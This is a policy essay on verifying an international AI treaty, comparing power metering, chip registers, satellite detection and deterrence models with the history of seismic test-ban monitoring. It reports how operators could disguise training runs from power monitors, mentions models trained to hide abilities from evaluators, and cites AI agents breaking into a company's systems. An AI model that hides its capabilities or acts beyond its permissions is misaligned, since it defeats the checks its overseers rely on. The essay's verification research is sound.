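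A power meter could help at sites that inspectors know about. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the training rhythm. Because the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, the paper adapts a sonar method for tracking a tone as its pitch drifts.

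In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator did not try to hide them. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of periods without a main training run. Of the eight ways of hiding a run that were tested, the most effective escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way. In small-scale training, hiding a run also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. With the same increase, a 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days, which would give a monitor more time to find it.

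False alarms would still be a problem. The daily test wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of observations, so inspectors who ran it every day at 100 sites would get about 37 false alarms a year. Other workloads with a regular cycle can also trigger it. Nobody has yet tested the method at a real data centre, and inspectors could not work out from the rhythm alone how many operations a run had used.

For that, inspectors would need records from inside the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes attaching devices to every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. The devices would compute hashes of the data, and an auditor could later demand the originals and check that they matched. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes checking random samples of records that the operator has committed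 to in advance. The chance of catching a false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of samples)

If 1 per cent of the records were false, an inspector who checked 300 at random would find at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. The inspector would not have to repeat the whole training run, which would cost as much as the original.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved runs would be extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed if inspectors could examine the hardware and question staff. That is plausible for a building the inspectors can enter, but they would first have to know it exists.

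### A cap on computing capacity

Existing data are more useful for verifying a cap on computing capacity than for the other two terms. The cap could apply to a whole country or to each cluster, and verifying the two versions would require different information.

A national cap depends on who owns the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

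Verifying a cap on each cluster requires knowing where the chips are, and the data on location are weaker than the data on ownership. When Koopmanschap and Barten made the comparison, Epoch AI had matched 78 per cent of the chips to an owner but only 15 per cent to a data centre. Its site database has grown a lot since then but still covers less than half of the world's capacity.

Some proposals would require far more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the agreement would require countries to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kilowatts, including their share of the power used by other computing equipment. The EU's energy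 reports start at 500 kilowatts, and satellite images would be useless for finding such a small cluster.

The supply chain offers a better way to track new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each chip before it was shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for new chips, but they do not address whether governments and companies would accept it.

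A register of new chips could soon cover most of the world's capacity if sales kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone amounted to 2 million H100 equivalents. But a strict cap would slow those sales, so older, unregistered chips would remain a larger share of the total.

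Countries would therefore also have to declare the chips they already had. Inspectors would need to check those declarations on site, and they would need the right to visit suspicious undeclared sites.

### A limit on dangerous capabilities

A treaty might instead prohibit models with certain abilities, such as attacking a power grid without human help. The institutes' tests, the Forum's exchanges and incident reports are the existing sources relevant to such a ban.

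Incidents can prove, without a benchmark, that a capability exists. OpenAI's agents, for example, showed that they could break into a real company's systems when they broke into Hugging Face. But a model with no known incidents could be harmless, well controlled or unreleased. The other two sources do little to show which, because the institutes' joint tests have covered only released models and the Forum's exchanges are confidential.

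Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing, and argues that both countries would benefit from sharing advances in testing and safety. Both countries can therefore test models, but they have not agreed on a test or a passing score, and the institutes' pilot showed that even cooperating teams can get very different results.

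Inspectors would also need access to models before release, time to look for abilities that developers had trained the models to hide, and proof that the tested model was the one later used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of such tests as a separate problem from locating chips or checking their use. The system MIRI describes is meant to help with this, because its records could show whether a data centre was running only approved models.

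None of these checks would detect a secret model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than earlier prohibited activities, because only chips and data centres leave a notable physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. It therefore places more emphasis on information from people, gathered through secure whistleblower channels and interviews with researchers.

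Governments could use a training compute threshold as a rough substitute for measuring capability, as the EU and California do. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Better training methods could undermine both conditions, because they let a developer get the same abilities from less compute. A treaty would then have to lower its threshold to cover smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

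### Could anyone find one cluster?

A cluster of 50,500 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month at 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, and would draw about 73 MW.

A site of this size could easily be missing from Epoch AI's database, which mainly covers larger ones, but it might still be possible to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

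After finding the building, a monitor would also have to distinguish it from many other candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw similar amounts of electricity.

Chip records leave even more room for doubt. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e:

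(1,600,000 − 290,000) ÷ 50,500 ≈ 26 clusters

The uncertainty alone is therefore equivalent to 26 clusters. The bottom of the interval would be enough for five, and the median for 13.

An analyst would have to account for the world's chips to within 50,500 H100e, or about 0.2 per cent of the global stock at the end of 2025, to rule out a single hidden cluster by subtraction. Current estimates are far less accurate than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for other owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by around 5 per cent, or a million H100e, enough for about 20 such clusters.

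The figure of 26 clusters assumes that someone could gather all the chips, that they all work and that fast networks connect them, so it is not a forecast of what China could secretly build. Many of the chips went to separate buyers, and some are older models that would be awkward to combine with newer ones. The interval also reflects outsiders' uncertainty. The Chinese government may know much more, and it could declare the chips if it joined a treaty.

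Other assumptions make the test too easy. The estimate excludes chips made in China and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The test also assumes that the developer uses one site and wants to finish within a month. A smaller cluster could do the same work more slowly, and Rahman warns that recent advances have made it more feasible to divide large training runs among several sites.

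Detection also depends heavily on the compute threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's rule begins, a one-month run needs only about 5,050 H100s and 7.3 MW, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably. At 10^24 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would ban training, it needs about 505 H100s, which use no more electricity than many ordinary commercial buildings.

### Eight sources are not eight witnesses

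Combining sources should improve the odds, provided that they do not all miss the same things. If two independent sources have chances *p* and *q* of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Two independent sources that each detect half of all violations would together detect 75 per cent. But if both relied on the same newspaper, they would detect the same half.

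Several sources on chips in China overlap in this way. Epoch AI's resale estimate draws on work by CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". On 30 April 2026 Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its figures on who owns the world's chips, so those figures can no longer be used to check the estimate. ChinaTalk also used Epoch AI's data for some of its figures on Nvidia chips in China.

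Overlap can also lead to double counting. Epoch AI acknowledges that the $1 billion worth of smuggled chips the Financial Times reported in 2025 may include some of the servers in the Supermicro case, so adding the two figures could overestimate the trade.

Company statements cause the same problem for training runs, because a developer could give Brussels the same false figure that it had published.

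Customs records provide a better check because two governments collect them separately. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Freight costs and delays could not explain a sixfold difference, although goods passing through free trade zones might explain part of it. If the missing $3.2 billion were servers priced as in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100e, enough for three or four clusters. The gap covers only one route and does not identify the buyers, but it supports the view that smuggling is extensive, and it does not rely on the same press reports.

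*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this principle to treaty design. It proposes six layers of verification, including mechanisms on the chips, devices outside them and information from staff. A government that had falsified the chips' records would still have to hide their power use from a meter and keep its engineers quiet.

### Likely enough to deter

A treaty could work even if the chance of detecting a violation were well below 100%, as long as governments thought cheating wasn't worth the risk.

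Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much lower. His model gives a country 2.5 points if both sides comply with a pause in AI development, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent

This is encouraging for a treaty built on imperfect data. But the point values are illustrative, and Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control. If undetected cheating were worth 4 points, the required chance of detection would rise to 50 per cent. A government that cheated despite a 32 per cent chance of detection would still have a 68 per cent chance of going undetected.

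Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that the most stable agreement is the one in which the first country to cheat gains the smallest advantage. In Gan's example, the leading country has 12 months to respond at the start of a pause. After two years it has only 5.7 months, because both sides keep adding computing power and a secret programme could therefore catch up faster. A monitoring system with a 32 per cent chance of detecting a violation within 12 months has only a 17 per cent chance of detecting one within 5.7 months.

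Some existing sources appear to come close to the 32 per cent threshold. Epoch AI's median guess is that 25 per cent of chip smuggling is discovered, though often too late to matter. Its site database covers an estimated 46 per cent of world capacity. If that were also the chance of finding a hidden cluster, and a power meter then had an 87 per cent chance of identifying the training, the combined chance would be 40 per cent. With the lower coverage estimate of 30 per cent, it would be 26 per cent. Both results are optimistic, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose a site unlikely to be in the database and would not willingly let inspectors install the meter.

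The chance of detection also depends on the size of the violation. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of finding any one hidden cluster in time, and each discovery was independent of the others, a government with four clusters would face a 34 per cent risk of having at least one found, just above Gan's threshold. With 26 clusters, the risk would be 94 per cent. Weak sources might therefore deter a large secret programme even if they could not deter a single run. This calculation would be too optimistic if one well-protected smuggling network supplied all the clusters.

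A single run of 10^26 FLOP might not be worth the risk of detection. Developers had passed that level by 2025, so a country would gain little by secretly matching it. If undetected cheating were worth only 2.7 points in Gan's model, a 12 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. The gain would be larger if the treaty had frozen development at a lower level, or if better methods allowed a run of that size to produce a much more powerful system.

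Gan's model also assumes no false alarms, but real monitors would produce them, like the 37 a year from power meters at 100 sites. If the other side might resume the race after any false alarm, a country would gain less from complying. Inspectors would have to resolve most alarms before either government acted on them, within the few months that Gan's model allows for a response.

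## How seismic data exchange became a treaty network, and what that implies for AI

The gaps in today's AI data need not be permanent. The test-ban network also grew out of data that scientists had collected for other purposes, mainly earthquake readings. More than 23 years passed between the first meeting of the network's designers and a working treaty data centre.

### From occasional meetings to a standing group

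In 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 180 "control posts" to detect nuclear tests, but it was never built. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says the treaty left out underground tests because scientists could not yet verify a ban on them satisfactorily. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and took part in much of what they describe.

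*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), another participant's account, describes how two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve little. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Its task was to specify the stations, communications and data centres that a monitoring system would need, while diplomats dealt with the ban.

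Sixteen countries, including the United States but not the Soviet Union, came to the first session that August. Soviet experts joined within a year, and Chinese experts had joined by 1986. North and Stead explain in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that every report and procedure needed unanimous agreement.

The group's first report, in 1978, divided the data into two levels. Every station would routinely send Level I data, a short description of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Stations would send Level II data, mainly the full recording, or *waveform*, only on request. This suited the telex lines of the time and let governments start sharing without handing over all their raw data.

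### Three tests and a handover

The group tested its design three times on a global scale. The figures for the third test are from August 1996.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 (49 with stations) |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 133 |
| Data | Basic readings | Readings and sections of waveform | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |
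| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

The 1984 test showed that countries could exchange readings but needed better equipment and more standardisation. The group then prepared for the next test in stages, one of which was a week-long trial with 24 countries in late 1990, according to the Conference on Disarmament.

The 1991 test was more ambitious and had more problems. Over 42 days, countries sent the four centres about 500 megabytes of data, an amount today's network carries in 20 minutes. Early results in a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991) show that about a fifth of the signal readings arrived late. The final bulletins were due after seven days, but most came a day or two late and a few at least 15 days late. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and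 few were in Africa or South America.

The four centres also disagreed. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. Reconciling their results was so complex that the group decided a future system should have a single centre.

The United States offered to host and pay for that centre during the third test. The centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. In May 1995 a database failure stopped the daily bulletin for a week, the only gap in five years. Throughout, analysts rejected about half of the events the software flagged and had to add events it had missed, which made up roughly a tenth of the final bulletin.

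NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reports that recruiting countries also took much longer than expected, and that many could join only with money or technical help from another government. The group's own assessment, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d’experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), called for better security, more backup equipment and procedures for authenticating data.

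Treaty negotiations began in 1994, while the experts were preparing the third test, and the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work. The treaty organisation's secretariat started in March 1997 with nine people. The Arlington centre kept producing bulletins until Vienna took over on 20 February 2000, and the United States donated the software. Many of the experts later worked for the new organisation or represented their countries there.

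### What made growth possible

Seismologists agreed on what a reading should contain long before they had a treaty. In 1991, fewer than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages contained format errors. The nearest AI equivalent is the OECD's incident report form, but the date and the developer are optional fields. There is no common format for training runs, and the American and European rules had different methods for counting operations.

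The two-level scheme could work for training runs too. A routine notice might give only the total number of operations, the dates and the site, and inspectors could ask for detailed records if something looked wrong. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that sharing general technical information about training compute, data and model design is unlikely to shift the balance between the United States and China, because leading companies in both countries probably understand it already. This argument supports the routine notice, but not the release of detailed records.

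Rivals took part from early on. In 1984 one of the three centres was in Moscow, and a week after the 1991 test began, a new satellite link connected it to Washington. But North and Stead write that objections to sharing continuous waveforms in real time disappeared only with the rapid political changes around the end of the Cold War. The group therefore worked for about 15 years with less data than a treaty would need.

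American and Chinese AI experts have no such exchange under a government mandate. The paper by Shih and colleagues, who include researchers from both countries, is closer to a 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. It took another seven years to set up the Geneva group. The official dialogue could move faster, but its start was not encouraging. Beijing announced it as a formal result of a summit in May 2026, and Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The Carnegie Endowment suggests leaving less sensitive exchanges to unofficial talks. Those may be easier to arrange, but Israelsson and Dahlman's experience suggests they would not be enough.

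Full-scale rehearsal exposed faults that would have been hard to find from the design alone, such as the disagreement between the four centres. The AI safety institutes have begun to rehearse capability tests, but nobody has done the same for compute. An exercise as long as the one in 1991 would be long enough to include a 29-day training run. Volunteers at 20 data centres could declare some runs and conceal others, while teams in several countries tried to detect the runs from satellite images and power readings.

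Public money paid for all this, but the funding was not always steady. In 1976 the US defence research agency ARPA cut the large group of seismometers it funded in Norway from 22 clusters to seven. Norwegian scientists used one of the remaining sites to develop a much smaller design, which ARPA later paid for and other countries copied. The best public data on AI data centres and chips come from Epoch AI, a private research group, and could stop if its funders lost interest.

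The condition that AI meets least well is a physical signal that each side can check for itself. Even in seismology, the signal was easy to misread. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of underground tests. In 1988 each country set off an explosion of similar size in a joint experiment. One Norwegian station measured the American explosion at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the difference in wave strength was:

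10^(6.9 − 5.1) ≈ 63 times

Most of this difference came from the rocks the waves had passed through. A Norwegian method based on a different type of wave put the Soviet explosion within the limit, and Ringdal and colleagues report that the dispute over size then ended.

In a similar joint experiment for AI, each country could carry out a training run of an agreed size while the other measured the site's power use. Inspectors would learn what power use to expect from a run of known size on Huawei and Nvidia chips. But they would still need permission to install a meter, whereas the seismologists could measure both explosions from Norway.

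### Extending an intergovernmental body

The international network of AI safety institutes already has a coordinator, published guidance and experience of joint tests. Its most useful next step would be a test with Chinese participants. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) covers the origins of the institutes' Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association would not have to become a full member to take part. Norway was only an observer at the Geneva conference, but it supplied the expert group's scientific secretary for 20 years.

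The network's ten members and China would all have to agree. The American government may be the hardest to persuade, since its science adviser has warned against letting the dialogue with China move towards global governance.

The most serious objection to joint tests with a Chinese body is that companies let the institutes test unreleased models voluntarily and might stop. A joint test could avoid this by using models that anyone can download, much as the seismologists practised mainly on earthquakes. This would build trust and common methods, but it would not give the testers access to secret models, whereas a seismic station that records earthquakes will also record a bomb.

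The OECD could extend its work on incidents more easily. It already plans to accept reports directly from governments, and it could require those reports to include the date, the AI system and the developer. Its member governments would have to approve any role in checking compliance with a treaty. China is not a member, so it would have little reason to trust the results unless the OECD gave it a say in how the system worked.

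### Linking national reporting laws

The EU already requires developers to notify it of large models. The next step would be for the European Commission and one other government to agree on a common notice and way of counting operations. They could then compare their figures for models that a developer had reported to both. EU law allows such exchanges if the other side agrees to protect confidential information.

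The United States could not yet be the other government, because it has no federal requirement to report compute. Congress or a president would have to create one. China already requires developers to register and test models, so its regulators could be partners if they were willing to collect compute figures as well.

Critics could fairly say that exchanging self-reports is not verification. A government that wanted to cheat could forward a false notice from its own developer, and no station in another country would record data showing it was false.

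Linked notices would still give inspectors a specific claim to check, but checking it would require a later agreement on meters or inspections. Without one, a treaty would mostly catch mistakes.

### Giving independent datasets official standing

Work on satellite-based estimates could proceed without the consent of the countries they cover. Governments could repeat the 1991 comparison by paying teams in the United States, China, India and Europe to estimate the power of the same 50 data centres from the same images. If the results differed widely, the governments would know the method was not ready for use in a treaty.

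The funders, the research teams and the image suppliers would have to agree. Frequent images of 100 sites would cost a few million dollars a year at most, far less than the Arlington centre cost in the 1990s. An international organisation could take over the database later, as the Vienna centre took over from the Arlington one. Its member states would then have to approve the budget and the rules on access.

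Even if images had official standing, they would not show which chips a building contains or what those chips are computing. Chip records could fill part of this gap, but sharing them is more politically difficult because American officials collect them to enforce export controls. A Chinese company that declared its Nvidia chips to a shared register might give Washington evidence for a prosecution or a reason for new sanctions.

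The register would probably need a rule barring governments from using declarations to enforce export controls. The US Commerce Department, and probably Congress, would have to accept that rule. Many American politicians would see it, with some justification, as an amnesty for smugglers. But without it, the owners of smuggled chips would have a strong reason to hide them, and those are the most important chips to register.

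### Should a monitoring body start afresh?

One could argue that all three routes are a mistake. The institutes' network has no Chinese member, and much of the information on chips exists because the United States wants to keep them from China. Beijing could reasonably regard a monitoring body built from these sources as an American intelligence operation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) also finds that the two countries are moving further apart.

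The history of the Geneva group supports part of this argument. The group included Soviet experts from the start because it belonged to a conference that included both blocs, and since it worked by consensus, they could block any report they disagreed with. The AI institutes, by contrast, would be offering China a place in a network that others had designed.

The United States paid for the large Norwegian seismic array in the late 1960s because Norway was a good place to record Soviet nuclear tests. In 2000 the same array became the first certified station in the treaty's monitoring network. The original agreement between Norway and the United States had allowed open sharing of the data, which helped. A dataset's original purpose may therefore matter less than whether both sides can see the data and have a say in how it is used.

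A new body would also have to start with much the same information. For example, inspectors under the US-China agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would need a first list of sites to visit and an estimate of how many chips to expect, and only the existing sources provide these publicly.

The choice is therefore mainly about who governs the data. Governments could create a new expert group with American and Chinese members and let it test, correct or reject the existing datasets. VERTIC (2019), a London organisation that works on treaty verification, has proposed an expert group for nuclear disarmament modelled on the Geneva group, and planned consultations in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America.

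Such a group could later drop some of the data sources it started with. The third seismic test used too many stations in North America, Europe and Australia because those were the ones available. Only 38 of its 90 auxiliary stations were part of the planned treaty network, which covered the rest of the world more evenly. The seismologists had 18 years to prepare before negotiations opened in 1994. AI experts may get much less time, which is a good reason to start with imperfect data and replace them later.
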